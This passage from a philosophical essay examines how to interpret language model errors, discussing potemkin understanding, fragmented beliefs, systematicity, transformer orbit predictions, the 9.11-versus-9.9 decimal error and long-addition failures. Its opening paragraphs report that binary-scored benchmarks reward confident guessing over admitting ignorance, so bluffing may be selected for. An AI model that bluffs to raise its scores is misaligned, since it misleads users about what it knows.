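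Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods. This is only indirect evidence about human raters. But developers want high scores, and if they select models for high scores, they will be selecting partly for confident guessing. On a theory like Millikan's, bluffing could then be part of the function of the model's states.

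Even the aim of answering truly leaves something open, because it doesn't tell us how much worse a false answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). For a model that is right with probability *p*, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

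which is above 0 only if p is greater than t. Suppose p is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the model should answer, and its expected score is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.9, its expected score is −3, so it should say that it doesn't know. If it answers anyway and happens to be right, it has still done the wrong thing by the standard of that test.

The birthday answers don't look like false beliefs either. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests it had no settled view. If its function is to answer truly, its fault was to write as though it had a settled view.

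A function of this kind lets us classify an error as a failure, but not identify the kind of failure. If a model's function is to answer English questions correctly, it fails when it answers that 27 plus 15 is 32, because "plus" means addition in English. The model could misunderstand addition, use a different concept, or grasp addition but have something interfere with its calculation. To show that it failed to apply a concept it grasps, we need evidence that it grasps the concept.

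### When malfunction becomes an excuse

Cohen defended human reasoners by attributing all their mistakes to performance rather than competence, and people can defend a language model the same way. Millière and Rathkopf limit such excuses by asking whether the cause of a failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. If it does, the failure counts against the system's competence.

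This gives the right result for Smith. He uses the same procedure when he answers 28 to 19 plus 19 as when he correctly adds 12 and 15. The procedure leaves out carrying, and he has no better one that something is preventing him from using. Treating carrying as an auxiliary demand would make Smith an otherwise competent adder, but by that standard a child who can add only single digits would be a competent adder too.

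It isn't always easy to tell a malfunction from a missing ability. Researchers gave models puzzles such as "ABC changes to ABE, so what does MNO change to?" The models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version required counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. This is plausible, but if we also excuse failures to keep several letters in order and to apply a rule to a new case, little of the original ability will be left to test.

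Whether a model's error counts as a malfunction also depends on what help the model needs to avoid it. A student who fails at mental arithmetic but succeeds with pen and paper probably already knew how to add. If she succeeds only with a calculator, her success shows only that she can use a calculator. Prompting a model to "work step by step" is more like giving the student pen and paper, while explaining when to carry is more like teaching her to add.

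Some real malfunctions can't be removed, so a model's failure to improve doesn't always show that it lacks the knowledge. A person with damaged speech may know a word that he can never say. But there should then be other signs that he knows it, such as pointing to the right picture. Similarly, researchers might find that a network computes the correct answer, 42, at an early layer and that a later step changes it to 32.

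Suppose a model keeps getting four-digit sums wrong, and its defender blames the way the digits are grouped into tokens. Researchers put spaces between the digits, but the model still fails. He then says it needs room to write out its steps, and it fails with that too. Finally, he suggests that memorised answers are interfering, but the researchers search the network and find none. Each suggestion was reasonable because it implied a specific result that the researchers could check. If he now insists that the model understands addition perfectly but some unknown factor always prevents it from showing this, no result could prove him wrong, and we have no reason to believe him.

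## Answers that fit no single concept

If a girl always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, one simple rule covers all her answers, and we can ask which concept lies behind it. Sometimes there is no such rule. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then tried to write lines in that scheme, but they didn't rhyme, and when researchers showed it the lines again, it seemed to recognise this. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this combination of answers "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". If they are right, it may be a mistake to ask whether GPT-4o had our concept of this rhyme scheme or a different one.

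### Right definitions and wrong examples

Suppose a man thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven. He will give the wrong definition, and the haikus he writes will all have one syllable too many. People's misunderstandings are usually consistent like this, so a teacher can check whether he understands haikus by asking a few questions.

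Mancoridis and colleagues make this idea precise. They take all the strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each string the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings such that

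if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for every x in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who gets the keystones right must therefore have the correct interpretation. This doesn't follow for a language model unless models misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets the keystones right but has the wrong interpretation. The term refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

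They looked for such cases in seven models, using 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they gave it three kinds of task: to say whether something was an example, to produce an example that met certain conditions, and to edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

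The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The paper doubles the classification error rate so that a model guessing between yes and no would score 1. The models therefore misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. When the paper also required some correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, the model's performance on further examples improved only modestly.

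A LessWrong forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that nobody gave people the same tasks for comparison. The second objection is serious because Mancoridis and colleagues claim that models fail in ways people don't. They give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make, but selected examples can't show how often people would fail. The post also halves all three failure rates to undo the doubling, but only the classification rate was doubled, so the post understates how often the models failed at producing and editing.

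Defining a concept and applying it may also be separate abilities. A music student can know that a perfect fifth spans seven semitones, sing one badly, and then hear that it was wrong. We wouldn't say that she has conflicting concepts of a fifth. GPT-4o did something similar with its rhymes, with the added disadvantage of working with tokens instead of sounds.

Some of the tasks were also hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to produce an example. But one such task was to invent a game whose equilibrium has a player choosing the first action with a specified probability, and someone who knows what an equilibrium is could easily get the algebra wrong. For the psychological biases, the models were usually good at producing examples but classified worse, on average, than in the other two domains. The items they classified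 were posts from a Reddit forum, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable disagreements.

These objections don't explain everything. Economics students wrote the game theory examples, and most of the models still misclassified about a fifth or more of them. So for these models, a correct definition was weak evidence that they could use the concept. They may still have had a single concept, because definitions and examples are different strings, and some function accepts the right definition and also gives all the model's wrong verdicts on examples. That function would be as contrived as plus\*, but we would need a different kind of evidence to rule out a single interpretation.

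### When a model disagrees with itself

Mancoridis and colleagues supply such evidence in the second half of their paper. They asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether each item it had produced was an example. If a model offers a pair of words as a slant rhyme and later says the pair isn't one, no single function fits both answers, because it would have to assign both 1 and 0 to the same string.

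They doubled these disagreement rates too, so that 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than chance. The overall score was 0.22, which is a disagreement in 11 percent of cases. The scores for the seven models that also did the earlier tasks were:

| Model | Classifying (doubled) | Producing | Editing | Self-disagreement (doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
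| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Mancoridis and colleagues infer that the models' concepts are incoherent. But if incoherence explained why the models misapplied concepts, the models that disagreed with themselves most should have done worst on the other tasks, and they didn't. Claude 3.5 disagreed with itself far more than Qwen2-VL but made fewer mistakes on all three tasks. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever disagreed with itself, yet it failed about half of the editing tasks. Seven models are too few to settle the matter, but the models' self-disagreement and their misuse of concepts may have different causes.

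A model with a single concept can also disagree with itself by making slips. Suppose it produces a bad example with probability *g* and, independently, misjudges an example with probability *j*. It disagrees with itself when it makes exactly one of these mistakes, so the probability of a disagreement is

g(1 − j) + j(1 − g).

If g is 0.08 and j is 0.03, this is about 0.105. Doubling it gives 0.21, almost exactly the overall score. So the score alone doesn't distinguish an incoherent concept from a coherent one that the model applies with occasional mistakes.

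Random slips, however, wouldn't recur in the same places. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) used a larger set of similar tests, covering ten models and 491 concepts, and ran 200 of them five times each. On average, 92 percent of a test's runs gave its most common result, compared with about 69 percent for five tosses of a fair coin. The figure was only slightly lower for tests in which the model usually disagreed with itself. Many of the disagreements therefore had a stable cause, which could be either a conflict between two ways of using the concept or something that regularly interferes with one of the steps.

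The newest models in this second study date from late 2025. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the ten models averaged 0.89 when they had to produce a valid example and then assess it, but only 0.60 when they had to list several examples. Mancoridis and Hitzig admit that a habit of saying yes can look like consistency. They also found that the more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified. A model can therefore be consistent without having the right concept.

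Mancoridis and Hitzig didn't repeat the test of defining a concept and then applying it, so the failure rates of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.40 describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave newer models a different task, with 1,244 items in which the prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning and the model has to apply it. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8 percent of them, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0 percent. This task is easier in one respect, because the prompt supplies the definition, but the results show that the best current models can reliably apply a definition.

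### Beliefs in compartments

People contradict themselves in stable ways too. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis wrote that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. If "roughly" means within 20 degrees, the first two beliefs imply an angle of at least 50 degrees between the street and the railway, so the three can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, that different situations called up different fragments, and that no fragment contained all three.

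Lewis had a theoretical reason to say this. He and Robert Stalnaker represented a person's beliefs as the set of possible situations in which all of those beliefs are true. No possible situation fits all three of Lewis's beliefs, so a single set would be empty and couldn't explain why he walked one way and not another. Two fragments give two sets, and each can guide him in its own circumstances. In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker used the same idea to explain how we can learn by pure reasoning, which on this view combines information we had kept apart.

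Andy Egan later argued in "Seeing and Believing" (2008) that fragmented beliefs can be good for a creature that picks up some of its beliefs unreliably, since a false belief then affects only part of what it does. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed the idea differently, proposing that we describe a subject by listing which information it can use for which purpose. Most people, for example, struggle to name an English word that ends in "mt" but can say at once that "dreamt" does. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother from his name more often than it could name him from hers, and this kind of description fits that difference well.

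A similar account might apply to a hypothetical language model that gives these answers in two separate conversations:

| Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| I'm flying from Reno to Los Angeles. Will I end up further east or further west? | Further west, because Los Angeles is on the Pacific coast. |
| Give the longitudes of Reno and Los Angeles, and say which city is further west. | Reno is at 119.8° W and Los Angeles at 118.2° W, so Reno is further west. |

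The second answer is right, although many people would give the first. If we pool the two answers, the model believes that each city is west of the other. If we put them in separate compartments, its reasoning in each looks sensible. In the travel compartment, it believes that Los Angeles is further west and may infer that the sun sets later there. In the map compartment, it compares longitudes correctly. Davidson's interpreter could then keep the rationality constraint by applying it to each compartment rather than to the model as a whole. Cherniak also used compartments to explain why people miss inferences that would be easy if they thought of both premises together.

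A change of answer doesn't require two compartments if the second prompt gave the model new information. In one of Wu and Xiao's examples, a contract uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names on a certain list. Without this definition, a model wrongly said that a distributor must report the misuse of a name that wasn't on the list. It answered correctly when the second prompt included the definition. The prompts about Reno, by contrast, give no information about where the cities are.

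Compartments are also too easy to add. Suppose we ask the model about Reno in 20 different ways, and it says "Los Angeles" 11 times and "Reno" 9 times. We can put the first 11 prompts in one compartment and the other 9 in another, and each compartment will be consistent. This split explains the answers only if we can tell which compartment a new prompt will fall into. If the model says "Los Angeles" whenever the question is about travel and "Reno" whenever the question mentions coordinates, we can predict its next answer. If we can sort the prompts only after seeing the answers, the compartments add nothing to the list of answers, just as an invented second character adds nothing when we have no other sign of a change of role.

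Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a standard that we can apply here, though he leaves language models for later work. Following Dennett, he counts a pattern as real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data much better than chance. He thinks that neural networks often understand things, but in fragments that are each reliable only locally. By his standard, two compartments for 20 prompts could be real, but 20 compartments with one answer each could not, because describing them would take no less space than listing the answers.

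Anyone who accepts holism must also reject very small compartments. If a belief about Los Angeles needs many other beliefs to have its content, a compartment with only one answer in it can't contain a belief. Larger compartments can share beliefs, as Lewis's did. His beliefs about the directions of the street and the railway were in different compartments, but both compartments contained the belief that the street and the railway were roughly parallel.

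We can also bring the two compartments together by showing the model both answers. It may then identify the conflict and withdraw the first answer, as Lewis changed his mind once he noticed the conflict in his own beliefs. But if it asserts both answers in a single sentence without identifying a conflict, we can no longer say that it never uses the two compartments together.

### Neither believing nor not believing

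Eric Schwitzgebel would question whether the model has two conflicting beliefs. In "In-Between Believing" (2001), he treated belief as fitting a pattern of dispositions, including what a person would say, do, feel and infer. Someone who fits most of the pattern has the belief and someone who fits hardly any of it doesn't, but for people in between, he thinks there may be no yes-or-no answer. His best-known example, from a later paper, is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is regularly more surprised when a Black student says something clever than when other students do. It would be misleading to say simply that she believes this or that she doesn't, and it is better to describe how she reacts and when.

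On this view, we know what it would be to believe that Los Angeles is west of Reno, but there may be no fact about whether the model believes it. The same could be true of having a concept. GPT-4o defined ABAB rhyme, wrote it badly and judged it fairly well, so perhaps it had partly mastered the concept and there was no further fact about whether it had it.

Schwitzgebel's account and fragmentation can support the same predictions about what the model will say. But fragmentation keeps the rationality constraint by treating each compartment as a coherent believer, whereas Schwitzgebel's account doesn't require the model's dispositions to be coherent anywhere. This makes his account more suitable when we can't find the boundaries of any compartments. It is also less informative, because we can't predict what the model will do next just from knowing that it is "in between". We would still need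 a description of its dispositions, and if we could summarise that description as two simple patterns, we would again be describing compartments.

The two answers about Reno contradict each other only if "west" means the same in both. If the model uses "west" to mean "nearer the Pacific" in conversations about travel, both answers are true and it has two concepts rather than two conflicting beliefs. To decide between these interpretations, we need to know whether the model can combine what it thinks about the cities in one conversation with what it thinks in the other.

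### Recombining concepts

Under the generality constraint that Gareth Evans proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), someone who can think that Ann is tall, and who knows what it is to be tired, must also be able to think that Ann is tired. A concept is an ability that a person can use in many different thoughts, so we shouldn't credit a system with the concept *tall* if it could use "tall" only of Ann.

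Evans's constraint requires only that the person can have these thoughts. She needn't believe them or reason well with them. A system that says 9.11 is larger than 9.9 has combined its concepts properly but reached a false conclusion. So a very bad reasoner could meet Evans's condition for having concepts, which is different from the rationality constraint.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related point about neural networks in 1988. People who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity. A system that builds thoughts out of separate symbols for the people and for introducing will have it automatically. A neural network needn't store these parts separately, so it might understand one sentence and not the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge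 Still Stands* (2026) that nobody has yet explained why a network should be systematic.

They stress that good behaviour isn't enough. If a language had only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*, a system could store them as a list and pass every test. But the list wouldn't explain why anyone who has one of the sentences has them all, since it would work just as well with one item missing.

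In 1981 Evans considered a larger case, with ten names and ten predicates that make 100 sentences. One speaker might learn the sentences separately, while another learns the 20 words and how to combine them. They say the same things, but we could tell them apart by what they lose when they forget something. If the second speaker forgets what one name means, he loses all ten sentences that contain it, whereas the first could lose any one of those sentences and keep the rest. Researchers can look for the same difference in a network by altering one part of it and checking whether all the sentences that contain a certain word change together.

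Goodale and Mascarenhas mostly discuss an attempt by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni to meet the challenge. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as repeating a disc three times. The network had to work out each new language from examples in its input. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it did poorly on rules only slightly different from those it was trained on, and was unsystematic even on many problems of a familiar kind. This is good evidence against Lake and Baroni's claim, but it concerns one network with specialised training, so it doesn't show that a large language model would fail in the same way.

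Failing to recombine concepts is a stronger reason to deny that a system has them than failing to apply a definition. The music student who sings a bad fifth can still think about fifths in many ways. But if a system could complete "a haiku has seventeen syllables" and could not interpret "this sonnet isn't a haiku", we would doubt that it was thinking about haikus even when it completed the first sentence correctly.

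### A different law of gravity for each question

Researchers have also tested whether a network that is good at one task has a single concept that it can apply to other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated movements of planets around their suns. The simulation followed Newton's laws, but the network was given only lists of positions at regular intervals. It learned to predict orbits very accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

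Newton's law says that the gravitational force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a small number of examples in which the answer was the force on a planet. A network that already used Newton's law to predict orbits should learn this quickly and get the other forces right. It produced poor forces instead. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of data, and found that the network's forces followed a "nonsensical" law. When they used a different sample of solar systems, they recovered a different law.

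They got a related result with networks trained on Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and taught a network the labels for a few games. If the network used the board position to learn the labels, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves. The networks showed only a weak tendency to do this. They tended to treat two positions as the same when both allowed the same next moves. Li and colleagues had shown that such a network carries information about the whole board, but it evidently need not use that information to learn something new.

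Vafa and colleagues conclude that the orbit network had picked up separate rules of thumb for different tasks. There was a new law for every sample of solar systems, which is what we should expect if describing these rules as compartments, one for each sample, explains nothing.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. To an untrained network, neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as distant ones, so it has to learn which points are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't calculate a force that depends on distance. As with the models that miscounted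 the letters in "DEEPSEEK", the form of the input hid something the task required.

Liu and colleagues then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training, which made the models less sensitive to their own small errors. With these changes, networks given many earlier positions computed the ellipse a planet was following and continued it, much as Johannes Kepler might have done, while networks given only the last few positions represented the forces in Newton's law.

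Kepler predicted orbits before anyone had Newton's concept of gravitational force. If someone had shown him a few arrows representing forces and asked him to draw the rest, he might have drawn nonsense, and a different kind of nonsense for each planet. That wouldn't have shown that his concept of an ellipse was confused. Similarly, a network that continues ellipses may predict all orbits by one coherent method without having a concept of force. The original orbit network may not have had even a coherent method, given how poorly it represented positions. But we can't tell from its strange laws of gravity, because those come from its answers about forces, which it never needed to consider to predict an orbit.

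## How to tell the readings apart, tested on decimals and addition

The invented system that ranks 9.11 above 9.9 and 3.125 above 3.8 may have a false belief about decimals, or it may be ordering software versions. Asking it to compare more numbers won't help us choose between these readings. On either reading, the system compares the digits before the point first and then the digits after it as whole numbers, so it should also rank 2.30 above 2.4 and 6.100 above 6.99.

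More comparisons can help us detect interference, though. If the system understands decimals but something about the string "9.11" misleads it, it should still rank 8.7 above 8.12.

### Questions other than "Which is larger?"

We could ask the system for 9.9 − 9.11, which is 0.79. If it believes that 9.11 is the larger number, it should expect a negative answer, and it might subtract 11 from 9 and say −0.2 or −0.02. If it is reading these as version numbers, subtraction doesn't apply, although it might say that the releases are two apart because 9.10 comes between them. If it understands decimals and only made a mistake in the comparison, it will probably say 0.79.

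A number line provides a similar test. As a decimal, 9.11 lies between 9.1 and 9.2, much closer to 9.1. Versions have an order but no fixed distances between them, so "closer" makes no sense for them. We could also ask about 9.11.2, which is an ordinary version number. A system that is ordering versions should place it just after 9.11, but a system that is thinking of decimals should object that it isn't a number.

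Or we could ask the system to convert 9.9 metres and 9.11 metres into centimetres. If it gets 990 and 911 and then corrects its first answer about which is larger, that answer was a mistake by its own standard, like the girl's mistake with the marbles.

We can also tell the readings apart by which correction works. Telling the system only that the numbers are decimals, not versions, should be enough if it was ordering versions. It won't help a system with a false belief about decimals, because that system already took the numbers to be decimals. It needs to learn that 9.9 is the same as 9.90. If it then ranks 3.8 above 3.125 without further help, it has probably given up the false belief.

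Models have shown this kind of recovery in experiments on real version numbers. *SemVerBench* (2026) tested models on the rules that package managers (programs that install software) use to decide which versions satisfy a request. In Cargo, one such package manager, a request for ">1" rules out every release of version 1, so the earliest acceptable version is 2.0.0. Models often took it to mean anything after 1.0.0 and accepted 1.0.5. With another kind of rule, GPT-5.1 got all 26 cases wrong in a focused check, which is far too regular for random slips. The paper identified three such misreadings, and stating the rules in the prompt corrected all of them. This suggests that the models could apply the right rules but had been using wrong ones.

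### An update with invented numbers

To see how much such tests can tell us, suppose four readings of our system start out equally likely: misunderstanding, different concept, random slip and systematic interference. We observe that the system gets every decimal comparison of the troublesome kind wrong, and then gets 9.9 − 9.11 right. By the rules of probability, each reading's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability of these observations if the reading is true. All the numbers below are invented.

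| Reading | Starting probability | Uniform comparison errors | Then 9.9 − 9.11 right | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.17 |
| Different concept | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| Random slip | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Systematic interference | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.78 |

The comparisons alone would nearly rule out random slips but leave the other three readings at about 0.33 each. The subtraction separates those three, so the result depends heavily on what we assume about it.

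We assumed that a system with the false belief would have a 0.2 chance of getting the subtraction right. But it might have learned to line up the decimal points, add a zero and subtract column by column without understanding why, in which case 0.6 may be a better figure. We also assumed that a system ordering versions would have a 0.05 chance of answering 0.79. But it might infer from the minus sign that these are decimals, which would raise the chance to something like 0.9. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others, except the last, which supposes the system got the subtraction wrong.

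| Change | Misunderstanding | Different concept | Random slip | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Misunderstanding often allows the right difference (0.6) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Different concept usually allows the right difference (0.9) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| The system gets the subtraction wrong | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The third row is the hardest to settle quickly. If the system takes "larger" in the version sense but reads a minus sign as arithmetic, the subtraction can't distinguish this from interference, so we need the question about 9.11.2 or one about metres. In the last row, a wrong difference is strong evidence against interference but hardly separates the first two readings. To separate them, we would have to look at which wrong difference the system gave.

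The starting probabilities matter as well. With the original figures, misunderstanding and interference would end up equally likely if we had started out thinking misunderstanding 4.5 times as likely. A teacher who has met the false belief in many children might reasonably start with that ratio for a child, but it is less clear that she should for a language model.

We can replace some of the invented numbers with measured ones. For example, researchers could tell a model that 9.9 and 9.11 are software versions, ask it for 9.9 − 9.11, and count how often it says 0.79. That rate would be a fair estimate of how often a system that really was ordering versions would give this answer.

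### What researchers have found about 9.11

*Number Cookbook* (2024) mentions the belief that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 among the surprising errors of otherwise capable models, and compares the models to a careless student who knows the method but gets the answer wrong. That comparison suggests a slip rather than a false belief, but an answer printed in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) suggests a false belief. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, compared 9.11 with 9.8. After noting that the whole-number parts were the same, it turned to the "decimal parts" and reasoned that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8.

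Here the model explicitly stated the whole-number belief. It also described the numbers as decimals, which counts against the version reading. But a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, and one transcript doesn't show that the model would say the same about other pairs.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested other pairs on a different small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using two question formats. One had the labels "Q:" and "A:", and the other ended with "Answer:".

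| Pair | Simple layout | Question-and-answer layout |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong |

A model that treated the digits after the point as a whole number, or that was ordering versions, would have ranked 8.12 above 8.7, 7.85 above 7.9 and 3.25 above 3.4. This model didn't, and it got even 9.8 and 9.11 right in the simple layout. Five pairs are not many, but the pattern fits interference much better than either of the other readings. Sandoval asked each question about 9.8 and 9.11 a thousand times, but set the model to pick its most probable token every time, so the repetitions add little.

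Sandoval also ran the model in the simple layout and copied the output of one layer's attention components, which bring in information from other tokens, into a run in the other layout. The model then answered correctly, and copying in the opposite direction produced the error. So something at that layer affects the answer. However, the copied activations came from a correct run on the same question, so they may have carried part of the answer. The method also failed to correct the model on 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval also claims that even-numbered attention components compare numbers and odd-numbered ones don't, but this needs testing on more models and questions.

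In 2024 the research organisation Transluce traced the error to internal features of a Llama model, including ones that respond to Bible verses and dates. Suppressing the Bible-verse features made the right answer more common. This looks like interference, but the model could also have been correctly putting verses in order, since chapter 9, verse 11 comes after chapter 9, verse 8. The two readings differ in how far the supposed concept extends. If the model was thinking of verses, it should also be ready to list what comes between 9:8 and 9:11, and it should have trouble subtracting one from the other. If the features affect only its choice between the two numerals, there is little reason to say that it was thinking of verses.

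Others blame the way numerals are split into pieces for the model. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of numerical failures, models often receive 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", and then compare the last pieces. This may well contribute to the error, but a model that only compared the last pieces would also rank 8.12 above 8.7, which Sandoval's model did not do.

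Some wrong comparisons come from the order in which the numbers appear. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) asked models to compare numbers written in different notations, and found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. Neither a false belief about size nor an unusual concept of size would explain that pattern, and swapping the two numbers would expose it. The paper also argues that models' activations contain more information about the size of numbers than their answers reveal.

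It isn't clear how common the decimal error still is. The review called it one of the most pervasive failures as recently as August 2026, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are small models from 2024. On a different task, comparing notations, the best open models with 7 or 8 billion weights got 70 percent right, while GPT-4.1 got over 92 percent. Today's frontier models may not make the same errors as small ones, so anyone explaining such an error in a frontier model should first check that it occurs.

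### When long sums go wrong

Addition has an advantage over decimals as a test because we can make the numbers longer without changing the rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, use this to turn Kripke's sceptical argument into experiments. They argue that a model that has learned the rule for addition should keep applying it to longer numbers, or get worse only gradually, and that a sudden collapse in accuracy suggests it learned something else.

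In one experiment, the prompt contained two numbers and a rule for adding them. The model had to add the last digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, keep the new carry, remove the digits it had used, and repeat. It had to record every step and then give the total. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 totals right with five-digit numbers, but 39 with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 to 0.

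Even the correct totals seldom came from the rule. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums had a correct record of the steps. For example, when it added 55900 and 40560, it wrote down a 0 for every column, so its record led to 100000, but it gave the correct total of 96460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct totals matched the end of its own record. The model removed the used digits correctly more than 99.9 percent of the time but got the carry right only about half the time, no better than always guessing the same carry. According to an appendix to the paper, even a more lenient comparison found no correct execution. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 24, but on either figure the recorded steps usually didn't produce the total.

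Barman and colleagues rightly conclude that a correct total doesn't show that a model followed the rule in its prompt. But this doesn't mean that the model lacks the rule for addition. A good bookkeeper given an unfamiliar form might add the numbers in her head and then fill in the form carelessly. She would still have the concept of addition despite the errors on the form.

We also shouldn't expect a model that means quus by "plus" to collapse on long numbers, because quus has a definite value for every pair of numbers. If a model switched to something like quus at 20 digits, its answers would follow another rule and be the same each time. Barman and colleagues counted only whether the whole total was right, so an answer with one wrong digit out of 35 scored the same as the answer 5. Their results can't show whether a model computed a different function or made scattered mistakes.

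Scattered mistakes alone would make long sums much harder. A 35-digit sum contains seven stretches of five digits. If every digit had the same independent chance of going wrong, a model that got 90 percent of five-digit sums right would get about

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

of the 35-digit ones right. Qwen3-32B got 39 percent, which is worse but not dramatically so. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the same calculation gives 0.82⁷, or about 25 percent, and it got none, so something besides independent slips must have affected it.

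Length also affects tasks that involve no addition. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on sums without tools. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length, then dropped faster than independent errors would predict. The same happened when the models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, a task that involves no carrying and in which each letter can be changed independently. The models presumably didn't lose their grasp of the alphabet at a certain length, so a similar collapse in addition is only weak evidence that they lack the concept of addition. It is evidence against purely random slips, since either earlier errors seem to make later ones more likely or length itself makes every step harder.

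If length is the problem, breaking the task up should help. Hou and colleagues tried this with a kind of multiplication from quantum mechanics that splits easily into parts, but not with addition. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to one half at a length of about 80 when it did the whole problem at once, and at about 136 when it worked in two parts.

Barman and colleagues also trained small models on sums up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got no sums right when the numbers had 23 or 24 digits. When they added markers to show which column each digit belongs to, the model got 34 percent right. The markers don't show how to add or carry, so part of the original failure must have come from failing to line up the digits. The rest could be a failure to apply the procedure or remaining trouble with the numerals.

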